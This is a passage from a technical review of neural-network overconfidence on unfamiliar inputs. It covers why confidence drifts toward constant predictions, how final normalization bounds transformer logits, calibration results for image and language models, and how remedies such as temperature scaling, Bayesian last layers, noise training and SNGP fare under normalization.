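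The unfamiliarity score also stops rising at 1, when the second classifier separates the two sets perfectly, so it can't measure how much farther the inputs move after that. The researchers note that a test set can get a high score even when it is just an unusual subset of the training data that the network handles well.

There were exceptions. When the researchers altered handwritten digits with a standard adversarial attack, which is designed to cause errors, the predictions moved away from the constant even though the altered digits were less familiar. Adding random black and white specks to faces had the same effect on networks that estimate age, but blurring the faces did not. The specks raised the estimated ages, so the researchers suspect that the networks responded to the uneven texture as if it were wrinkles.

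### Small features and large biases

In the proposed explanation, each weight matrix of a trained network strongly amplifies a few directions and nearly ignores the rest. The features (internal vectors) of training inputs lie mostly along the amplified directions, and those of unfamiliar inputs less so. Multiplying unfamiliar features by the weights therefore gives a smaller result, and this shrinkage compounds from layer to layer. Near the output, little of the input's signal is left, so the biases largely determine the prediction.

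Kang and colleagues checked each step on rotated digits and noisy CIFAR-10 photographs. In the later layers, the product of weights and features shrank as the rotation or noise increased. They also calculated the networks' output with the features at a late layer set to zero, and it was close to the optimal constant solution. In both exceptions above, the features grew instead.

This is compatible with the 2019 theorem because natural shifts mainly change an input's direction, whereas ray scaling changes only its length. The theoretical part of the paper analyzes ReLU networks but allows only inputs of length 1 or less, which excludes ray scaling.

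The two-unit network from the first section can show both effects. Its logit gap is the first entry of the hidden vector. Take (2, 1) as the familiar case and (0.2, 2.2) as an unfamiliar one of nearly the same length, then multiply the unfamiliar vector by 35:

| Hidden vector | Length | Confidence without RMSNorm | Confidence with RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.24 | 0.881 | 0.780 |
| (0.2, 2.2) | 2.21 | 0.550 | 0.532 |
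| (7, 77) | 77.3 | 0.999 | 0.532 |

Turning the vector away from the direction that determines the output lowers confidence almost to 50%. Without normalization, lengthening the turned, unfamiliar vector still raises confidence toward 100%, but reaching the same confidence takes an α ten times as large as for the familiar vector.

The drift toward the optimal constant solution can also stop far short of it. On smoothed noise, Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 82.5%, while the optimal constant solution would have a confidence of 10%.

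### Does the mechanism survive normalization?

Unfamiliar inputs can lower confidence by producing small features even when a normalization layer gives every vector the same length. The layer sets the length of the vector that enters a weight matrix, but not how much of that vector lies along the directions the matrix amplifies, so the product can still be small. This is why the unfamiliar vector in the table has low confidence with RMSNorm too.

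In an appendix, Kang and colleagues compare otherwise identical networks trained with no normalization, batch normalization or layer normalization. They used a four-layer network for digits and AlexNet, an early convolutional network, for CIFAR-10. All three versions behaved similarly, so the mechanism can still operate with layer normalization. However, these small image networks, unlike transformers, have no attention.

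The absence of biases is a bigger obstacle to extending the explanation to current language models. If a layer computes Wφ + b, where φ is the feature vector, and is followed by a normalization, the result approaches Norm(b) as Wφ shrinks. Norm(b) is the same for every input, so the network still reverts to a constant. Without the bias, shrinking Wφ doesn't change Norm(Wφ), apart from the effect of ε. RMSNorm has no learned shift and the SwiGLU layers described earlier have no biases, so any default prediction in models built from them must have another source.

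Specialized neurons could move a transformer's predictions on unfamiliar text toward the frequency of each token in the training text, which is the optimal constant solution for next-token prediction. Stolfo and colleagues found that the less confident Pythia 410M was, the closer its prediction came to these frequencies. They also found last-layer neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. One of them brings the prediction closer to the token frequencies by suppressing common tokens, evidently because the model otherwise predicts them too often. These measurements concern uncertainty in general and don't establish that unfamiliar text has this effect.

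### A constant prediction can be a confident one

Rocha and colleagues treat the drift toward a constant as a real counterexample to the idea that networks diverge far from their data, so they limit their claim to unnormalized regression networks. One reason they give for this limit is that softmax outputs can't diverge. The probabilities are bounded, but the logits behind them can still diverge, so a classifier can still become overconfident.

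They also argue that a plausible constant may be more dangerous than a visible explosion because it arouses less suspicion. This is convincing for regression. If an age estimator returned 35 for every unfamiliar face, a single answer wouldn't reveal the failure, but an estimate of 900 would. In a classifier with balanced classes, the constant has low confidence, which serves as a warning. But if 98% of the training scans are healthy, the optimal constant solution gives "healthy" a probability of 98%, and a network that falls back on it will be very confident about unfamiliar scans.

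Fine-tuning can change what a language model predicts on unfamiliar inputs. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. They ranked questions as more unfamiliar the less probability the original model gave to the right answer. When the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A to D, the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions approached 25% for each option. When half of those answers were B and half were C, the predictions approached 50% for each of the two.

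The same paper tested models that judge whether an answer is correct. The models learned to rate unfamiliar answers as correct, including wrong ones, if every unfamiliar training example was a correct answer, and as incorrect if every such example was incorrect. So a model can return to its default as predicted and still be confidently wrong.

In a further experiment, Kang and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. A blind guess among four options earns −1.75 on average. The models guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining to answer also earned −3, but declined when doing so earned 0. All these experiments test unfamiliarity only in the sense of missing knowledge, because the questions had the same form as those in training.

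### Image transformers on altered photographs

Image classifiers allow a more direct test because an experimenter can corrupt a photograph gradually. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that calibration error generally rises with such corruption, but that calibration was more robust in Vision Transformers than in earlier models.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The tests used 19 kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity, plus two sets of new photographs, one made up of images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. The older transformers, ViT and Swin, became more overconfident as the corruption got worse, and so did ResNet. The newer transformers, BEiT and EVA, started out underconfident, so their calibration improved at first when a shift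 raised their confidence relative to their accuracy.

On the milder set of new photographs, expected calibration error rose by 0.016 to 0.051 in the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 in the newer ones. The newer group also includes ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, which stayed underconfident even under severe shifts. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with a calibration error of 0.094, while ViT was right 81.8% of the time with an error of 0.038.

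These results are relevant to the effect of distance from the training data, at least within the range of valid images. They don't contradict the drift toward a constant, because confidence can fall while overconfidence grows. For example, if corruption cuts a network's accuracy from 80% to 40% and its confidence from 82% to 60%, its overconfidence rises from 2 percentage points to 20.

Architecture explains little of the split. BEiT and ViT have closely related designs, but BEiT was first trained to fill in hidden parts of images. When Hekler and colleagues retrained the networks on photographs of skin lesions and tested them on corrupted versions, calibration error rose with classification error in every design, including BEiT and ConvNeXt. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet comes from training, particularly pretraining on huge numbers of similar images.

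On uncorrupted medical images, the convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers in all four datasets. This included ResNet, which the 2019 theorem covers, doing better than ViT, which has a final normalization. If the theorem determined how overconfident networks are in practice, ResNet would be expected to do worse, though these results measure ordinary miscalibration rather than overconfidence far from the data.

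Corrupted photographs still show an object, so none of these tests repeats the 2019 experiment on pure noise.

### Language models on nonsense and unanswerable questions

The closest equivalent of a noise image for a language model is a string of random characters. In *The Randomness Floor*, Hryszko (2026) gave three large transformers such strings, along with nonsense syllables, empty prompts and ordinary text, and measured how confident their predictions were over about 500 generated tokens. The measure is 0 if the model gives every token the same probability and 1 if it is certain of the next token. The average was lower after random characters (0.27) and nonsense syllables (0.29) than after ordinary text (0.34).

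As reported, nonsense makes the models slightly less confident but leaves them far from spreading probability evenly across all tokens, but this is weak evidence because the numbers look wrong. For Llama 3.3 70B, a value of 0.30 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among almost 4,000 tokens. The average entropy that Baroni and colleagues measured for GPT-2 Medium, a much weaker model, corresponds to about 0.74 on the same scale. The variation within each text is also close to the mathematical maximum, which would require nearly every prediction to be either almost certain or almost random. An error in recording the logits seems possible.

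Evidence on unanswerable questions is better, though it concerns the confidence that models state in words, not their softmax output. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 commercial models, since replaced by newer ones, 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Fifty were unanswerable, such as what color a certain kiosk in Madrid was on a given day. On these, the models typically stated 25% confidence, the right figure for a blind guess, even though some guessed right much more often than that. The prompt made this easier by explaining that 25 means guessing at random.

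Overconfidence was worst on spatial puzzles and on questions about exact words in well-known books. The worst-calibrated model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answered 55% of all questions correctly with a calibration error of 0.34, but it was slightly underconfident on the unknowable ones. So overconfidence didn't increase as the model could know less about the answer. The books are among the most familiar texts, and the errors on them are ordinary miscalibration.

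Models that can state low confidence when asked often still answer questions they should decline. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Larger models were little better at declining to answer, and training models to reason at length made them 24% worse at it on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to decline the unsolvable ones.

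Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, distinguish confidence that doesn't match correctness from a model's misjudgment of its own competence. Failing to decline an unsolvable problem may involve neither, if the model correctly detects that the problem is unsolvable but answers anyway. None of these failures measures how far an input is from the training data, since an unanswerable question can consist entirely of familiar words and ideas.

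Overconfidence also depends on difficulty. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, and underconfident on the easiest ones. This pattern arises whenever confidence varies less than accuracy. If accuracy ranges from 30% on the hardest test to 95% on the easiest, but confidence only from 60% to 85%, the model is overconfident by 30 points on the hardest and underconfident by 10 on the easiest. Unfamiliar questions are often hard, so when a test compares them with familiar ones, an effect of difficulty can look like an effect of distance from the training data.

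### Post-training raises confidence on familiar questions

Many models become much more overconfident during post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which merely continues text, into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared both versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects. They took confidence directly from the probabilities of the tokens A to D and calculated the expected calibration error over all four options:

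| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training alone raised the calibration error by 0.13 on average, and the chat format added another 0.03, while accuracy rose slightly. The two versions of each model have the same layers, normalization and activation functions, and they answered the same questions. Neither architecture nor distance from the pretraining data can explain the difference, so this is ordinary miscalibration.

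When Baroni and colleagues removed every LayerNorm from GPT-2 Medium, calibration error on ordinary text rose by about 0.015, roughly a tenth of the average increase from post-training and the chat format. The comparison is loose because the first figure is for next-token prediction and the second is for exam questions.

Post-training seems to barely change the weights of the neurons that lower confidence through the final normalization. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found mostly the same neurons of this kind in base and post-trained models, with very similar weights. But weights alone don't determine how strongly a neuron responds to a given text, so post-training could still make these neurons less active.

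Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed post-trained models a question with a proposed answer, placed either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message, and asked whether the answer was correct. On average, the models gave "true" a probability 16 points higher when the answer appeared to be their own. When the models rated their confidence in words from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 27 points on a 100-point scale. The question and answer were the same in both placements, so their familiarity can't explain the extra confidence.

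## Do remedies designed for ReLU networks still work in a transformer?

A final normalization changes what nearly every remedy can guarantee far from the data. Temperature scaling limits a transformer's confidence, although it can't help a ReLU network arbitrarily far from the data. Other remedies rely on a signal that grows with distance, which disappears after the final normalization because every vector there has about the same length. Some can recover the signal from the input or the residual stream instead, but only for inputs that can grow in magnitude.

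### Temperature scaling

In a ReLU network, dividing all logits by a temperature T only postpones high confidence to a larger α. In a transformer with a final normalization, where no logit gap can exceed some number B, it lowers that limit to B/T, and the confidence ceiling falls to

1/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−B/T))

In the two-unit network with its output weights multiplied by 5, RMSNorm keeps the gap along the ray at 6.325 and confidence at 0.998. A temperature of 5 reduces the gap to 1.265 and confidence to 0.780 at every α.

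This guarantee holds, but a low ceiling on confidence also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. With ten classes and B = 27.7, which is what a width of 768 allows if the output rows are at most 1 apart, limiting confidence to 90% requires a temperature of about 6.3. A familiar input whose top logit leads all the others by 10 would then drop from 99.96% confidence to 35%. Developers normally choose T to make confidence match accuracy on familiar data, which may leave the ceiling very close to 1.

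### Being uncertain about the last layer

Ordinary training produces one weight vector μ for the last layer. A Bayesian treatment instead averages the predictions of a range of plausible weight vectors, described by a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. Where those predictions differ, averaging pulls confidence toward 50%.

Kristiadi and colleagues analyzed this for two classes. If φ is the last hidden vector, the logit gap has mean m = μ·φ and variance v = φᵀΣφ. The average prediction has no exact formula, but replacing the logistic function with a normal distribution curve of similar shape gives

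confidence ≈ σ(|m| / √(1 + πv/8))

The Bayesian step therefore acts like a temperature that varies by input. It never changes the predicted class, because dividing m by a positive number doesn't change its sign. Developers often calculate Σ with the Laplace approximation, which uses the curvature of the training loss around the final weights and so works on a network that is already trained.

In a ReLU network, m grows like α and v grows like α², so the numerator and denominator of the fraction grow at the same rate, and confidence tends to a constant below 1. In the two-unit network, μ is (1, 0). If Σ is the identity matrix, the hidden vector (2α, α) gives m = 2α and v = 5α², and confidence tends to 0.806.

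An RMSNorm before the output limits the squared length of the hidden vector to 2, so v can't exceed 2. Along the same ray, m is always 1.265, and the Bayesian step lowers confidence from 0.780 to 0.720 at every α.

As a guarantee that confidence stays away from 1, the Bayesian step is now redundant, since the plain transformer already has a ceiling. The level of the limit can still matter, though. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that confidence in the limit is at most

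σ(‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8))

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. They state this for ReLU features, but the last-layer version doesn't depend on them. The mean m is at most ‖μ‖·‖φ‖ in size and v is at least λ‖φ‖², so the length of φ cancels and the bound holds for any hidden vector at any distance. In a two-class model of width 768 with ‖μ‖ = 1, normalization alone allows a confidence within 10⁻¹² of 1. The Bayesian bound with an identity covariance is 0.831.

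Real covariances may be much smaller in some directions, because data constrain the weights. If the standard deviation in the best-determined direction is 0.1 instead of 1, the bound rises to about 1 − 10⁻⁷. Assuming a larger prior variance can widen the distribution, but Kristiadi and colleagues note that this also makes the network underconfident near its training data.

In a transformer, v depends only on the direction of the final vector. It can be larger in directions that were rare in training, where the data do little to constrain the weights, but it can't grow with distance along a ray.

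Kristiadi and colleagues also analyze a version that treats every layer's weights as uncertain. In a pre-norm transformer, this extra uncertainty disappears far from the data. The final vector tends to Norm(e + r/α), where e is the embedding and r is the sum of what the sublayers add. Changing a sublayer's weights affects only r, so the effect on the logits shrinks like 1/α and the contribution to v like 1/α². The model is therefore less uncertain far from the data than near it, because the uncertain sublayer weights no longer affect the answer.

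### Adding variance that grows with the input

A limit of 0.806 is still far from the ideal 0.5. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) traces the remaining overconfidence to the finite number of ReLU units, which makes the variance grow only quadratically. Its remedy adds the variance that infinitely many further units would contribute. If these units switch on at regular intervals out to infinity, a larger input switches on more of them, and each adds variance from its own uncertain weight.

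For a single input number x, the added variance is s²|x|³/3, where s² is a constant that the developer chooses. For several inputs, the added variance is the average of these terms. The mean prediction doesn't change. m grows like α, while the square root of the variance grows like α^1.5, so the fraction in the confidence formula tends to 0 and confidence tends to 50% with two classes. The paper proves that confidence tends to 1/K with K classes.

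With s² = 0.01 and the input (2α, α), the added variance is 0.015α³. The table applies it to the two-unit network with and without an RMSNorm before the output:

| α | ReLU, last-layer Bayesian | ReLU, with added variance | RMSNorm, last-layer Bayesian | RMSNorm, with added variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.761 | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| 5 | 0.804 | 0.803 | 0.720 | 0.689 |
| 100 | 0.806 | 0.778 | 0.720 | 0.504 |
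| 1,000 | 0.806 | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.5001 |

The remedy works better with normalization than without it, because the mean no longer grows. Any variance that increases without limit would then bring confidence down to 50%, so cubic growth isn't necessary.

The last column depends on measuring the size of the raw input. This is possible for pixel values, dates and other numbers, so the guarantee carries over to a transformer for those inputs. If the added variance depended on the normalized final vector instead, it would be the same at every α.

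The method is harder to apply to text because token embeddings come from a finite table, so the added variance has a maximum. The method also assumes that familiar inputs lie near the origin and unfamiliar ones farther away. But in models with separate input and output embedding tables, tokens that never occurred in training have unusually short embeddings, so the method would add less variance for them than for common words.

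The added variance could also be based on the length of the residual stream just before the final normalization. In a pre-norm model, this length grows when the embedding is scaled up, but it also varies on ordinary text. The confidence-regulating neurons that Baroni and colleagues tested already lower confidence by lengthening the residual stream, so the added variance would lower confidence a second time.

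### An extra class for unfamiliar inputs

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, leave the original logits to grow but add a class that grows faster. Its logit is

w·φ² + b

where φ² is the last hidden vector with each entry squared and all the weights in w are positive. The developer trains this class on a separate collection of unfamiliar inputs.

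The paper proves two theorems about inputs scaled by α. In any network with this extra class, no original class's probability tends to 1. In a ReLU network, the extra class also has the highest probability in the limit, for almost every input. The second theorem assumes that no two hidden features have the same slope in any region. This is much stronger than the 2019 theorem's similar condition on classes, since any two ReLUs that are off in the same region violate it by both having a slope of zero. The proof seems to require only one feature that keeps growing.

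With a final normalization, the first theorem adds nothing. Rashid and colleagues say themselves that networks with LayerNorm don't become arbitrarily confident far away.

The second theorem fails because the squared features no longer grow. If the final layer is an RMSNorm with scales of 1, the squared entries add up to d for every input, apart from the effect of ε. With equal weights, the extra logit is then the same for a clear photograph and for pure noise. With unequal weights, it depends on the vector's direction, so the model can still learn to assign some unfamiliar inputs to the extra class, but it is not guaranteed to choose that class far from the data.

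In the two-unit network, let both weights be 0.1 and the bias −5. Without normalization, the extra class's probability is 0.1% at α = 1, 7.6% at α = 5 and practically 100% at α = 10. With RMSNorm, it is 0.2% at every α.

Computing the squares before the final normalization would restore the effect. In a pre-norm model, the extra logit would then grow like α² as the embedding at that position is scaled up by α, while the ordinary logits stayed bounded. But this change would also cause false alarms wherever the residual stream has a large norm for other reasons. At the first token of a text in GPT-2 Medium, the squared entries add up to about 13 million, so the weights would have to be tiny, or the bias very negative, to keep the extra class from winning there. With smaller weights, the embedding would have to grow further before the extra class won.

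### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues proposed a remedy that doesn't depend on the architecture. They filled half of each training batch with noise images and added a penalty equal to the logarithm of the network's confidence on them. The penalty is lowest when every class has the same probability. They made half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training photographs and used uniform noise for the rest. They then blurred all of the noise images and rescaled them to restore the full range of pixel values.

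A stronger version, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), first searches near each noise image for the image the network classifies most confidently. It takes 40 small steps in the direction that raises confidence, changing no pixel value by more than 0.3, and then applies the penalty to the resulting image. This lowers confidence around each noise image as well as at the image itself.

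Neither version guarantees low confidence at every α. In a ReLU network, confidence can be low at α = 10 and high at α = 1,000, because the logits can still have different slopes.

Noise training is more promising in a transformer with a final normalization. The logits approach fixed values along almost every ray, so if training makes confidence low at an α where they have nearly settled, it stays low for all larger α. Noise training could therefore keep confidence low in the directions it covers. It would still not guarantee low confidence in other directions, and there are many to cover because an image has thousands of dimensions.

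For text, the nearest counterpart of uniform noise is a sequence of random tokens, and the counterpart of shuffled pixels is a text with its tokens shuffled. Tokens can't be changed by small amounts, so the search for a worst case would have to replace whole tokens or move their embeddings, and most of the embeddings it reached would not correspond to any token.

The target is also harder to choose for a model that predicts the next token. Equal probabilities are a sensible response to nonsense when a model sorts messages into ten categories, but they may be wrong for next-token prediction. In shuffled text, common words are still more likely to come next than rare ones, so the best prediction is closer to the overall token frequencies. And if 100 random tokens appear twice in a row, the second half is predictable from the first, so high confidence is correct. Penalizing confidence on all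 random text could therefore damage a model's ability to copy. Image classifiers don't have this problem with noise images, because none of them contains an object to recognize.

### Methods that preserve distance

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) argues that uncertainty should depend on an input's distance from the training data, with equal class probabilities far away. This is a stronger requirement than a limit on confidence. Equal probabilities are the safest prediction when nothing is known about the correct class. With ten classes, this prediction has a log loss of ln 10, about 2.3, whichever class is correct. Any other prediction gives at least one class a probability below 10%, and the loss is larger if that class is correct.

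Their method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), has two parts. The first replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process, which compares the hidden vector h with the hidden vectors h_i of the training examples through

exp(−‖h − h_i‖²/2)

Far from all the h_i, these similarities vanish, so the mean of every logit returns to 0 and its variance rises to a maximum. Each class then gets the same probability. The RBF network that Hein and colleagues contrasted with ReLU networks behaves similarly.

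The second part has to make sure that distant inputs also have distant hidden vectors. The requirement, for any two inputs x and x′, is

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

with both constants positive. The lower bound matters most here, since it prevents the network from giving a distant input the same hidden vector as a familiar one.

Liu and colleagues use a known result about residual blocks of the form x + g(x). If g changes by at most c times the change in its input, with c below 1, N blocks satisfy the requirement with L₁ = (1 − c)^N and L₂ = (1 + c)^N. Spectral normalization enforces this limit by shrinking a weight matrix whenever its largest stretching factor is too high. For 12 blocks and c = 0.5, L₁ is about 0.00024. The guarantee holds for an infinite α, but two inputs may have to be about 20,000 apart to ensure that their hidden vectors are at least 5 apart.

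#### What normalization does to the lower bound

A normalization layer rules out any positive L₁ because it can map distant hidden vectors to the same point. In the two-unit network, the hidden vectors (2, 1) and (2,000, 1,000) are about 2,234 apart, but RMSNorm maps both to (1.265, 0.632). A Gaussian process applied to the normalized vector is therefore as confident about the distant input as about the familiar one.

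A distance-based remedy can still detect an unfamiliar direction. At a width of 768, two perpendicular normalized vectors are about 39 apart, so their similarity is practically zero. The guarantee therefore concerns angle rather than distance, and it holds only if the layers before the normalization give unfamiliar inputs a different direction from familiar ones.

SNGP's developers count transformers among the networks built from residual blocks, and they tested the method on BERT. But the blocks in their result contain no normalization, while BERT normalizes the sum after every sublayer, so the result as stated doesn't cover BERT. Limiting the weight matrices also doesn't bound how fast the output of dot-product attention can change when its inputs are unbounded.

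A pre-norm transformer preserves large distances more simply, without spectral normalization. Its final stream is the embedding plus a remainder of length at most R, so two embeddings a distance D apart lead to final streams at least D − 2R apart. A Gaussian process applied to the stream before the final normalization would therefore return to equal probabilities as the embedding grows. This has little value for ordinary text, because the largest distance between two token embeddings may be well below 2R.

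Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) say in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that the relevant distance between two sentences is their difference in meaning, not the number of tokens that differ. For text, difference in meaning is a more useful notion of distance than scaling. However, spectral normalization can preserve only the distances between the vectors that enter the network, and it is a separate assumption that those distances reflect meaning.

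#### How strictly do the methods keep distances?

Liu and colleagues call strict preservation "both impossible and likely undesirable" because networks usually compress their inputs into fewer dimensions and a tight limit on g restricts what they can learn. Liu and colleagues treat the limit as a setting to tune, and the software library described in *probly* (2026) sets it to 6.0. Any limit of 1 or more removes the lower bound, because it allows g(x) = −x, which would turn every input into zero.

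SNGP also approximates the Gaussian process, replacing exact similarities with ones computed from about a thousand random cosine features. Cosines don't fade with distance. With 1,024 features, the similarity between two very distant vectors fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The logits remain bounded but don't converge to zero, and Liu and colleagues observed periodic artifacts of this kind in a one-dimensional test.

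Recent descriptions repeat the claim about distance loosely. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) says that SNGP approximately preserves distances in input space. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) finds that the variance of SNGP and two other methods rises with distance from three clusters of points. That test uses a network with one hidden layer of 200 SiLU neurons. It extends only 1 unit beyond the range of the training data, so it illustrates behaviour near the data but doesn't establish a limit far from it.

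Spectral normalization may also be useful for some reason other than preserving distance. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026), it made groups of networks preserve distances better but did not improve their uncertainty estimates. The comparison covered only the closest quarter of input pairs, so it provides little evidence about inputs far from the data.

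#### A transformer with a Lipschitz limit

*Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2023) adapts the idea to image transformers. Its model, LRFormer, scores two tokens by the squared distance between a query and a key instead of their dot product, then divides by the overall size of the queries and of the tokens. Multiplying every token by α multiplies both the squared distance and the divisor by α², so the scores stay the same and attention doesn't collapse onto one token.

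Ye and colleagues derive an upper limit on how fast each layer's output can change, and argue that such a limit prevents overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. Far from the data it doesn't, because the logit gap can still grow forever at a limited rate. In the two-unit network, for example, the logit gap never changes faster than the input, yet confidence passes 99.9% at α ≈ 3.45.

The upper limit is also extremely loose. Each LayerNorm multiplies it by N/√ε, where N is the width. This factor is about 240,000 when N = 768, ε = 10⁻⁵ and the scales are 1, and every layer has two LayerNorms.

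LRFormer's outputs are bounded far from the data for a different reason: each layer ends in a LayerNorm. This also means that no lower bound on distances can hold over an unlimited input space. LRFormer can use a Gaussian process as its output layer, but if that layer receives the normalized vector, its output can depend only on the vector's direction.
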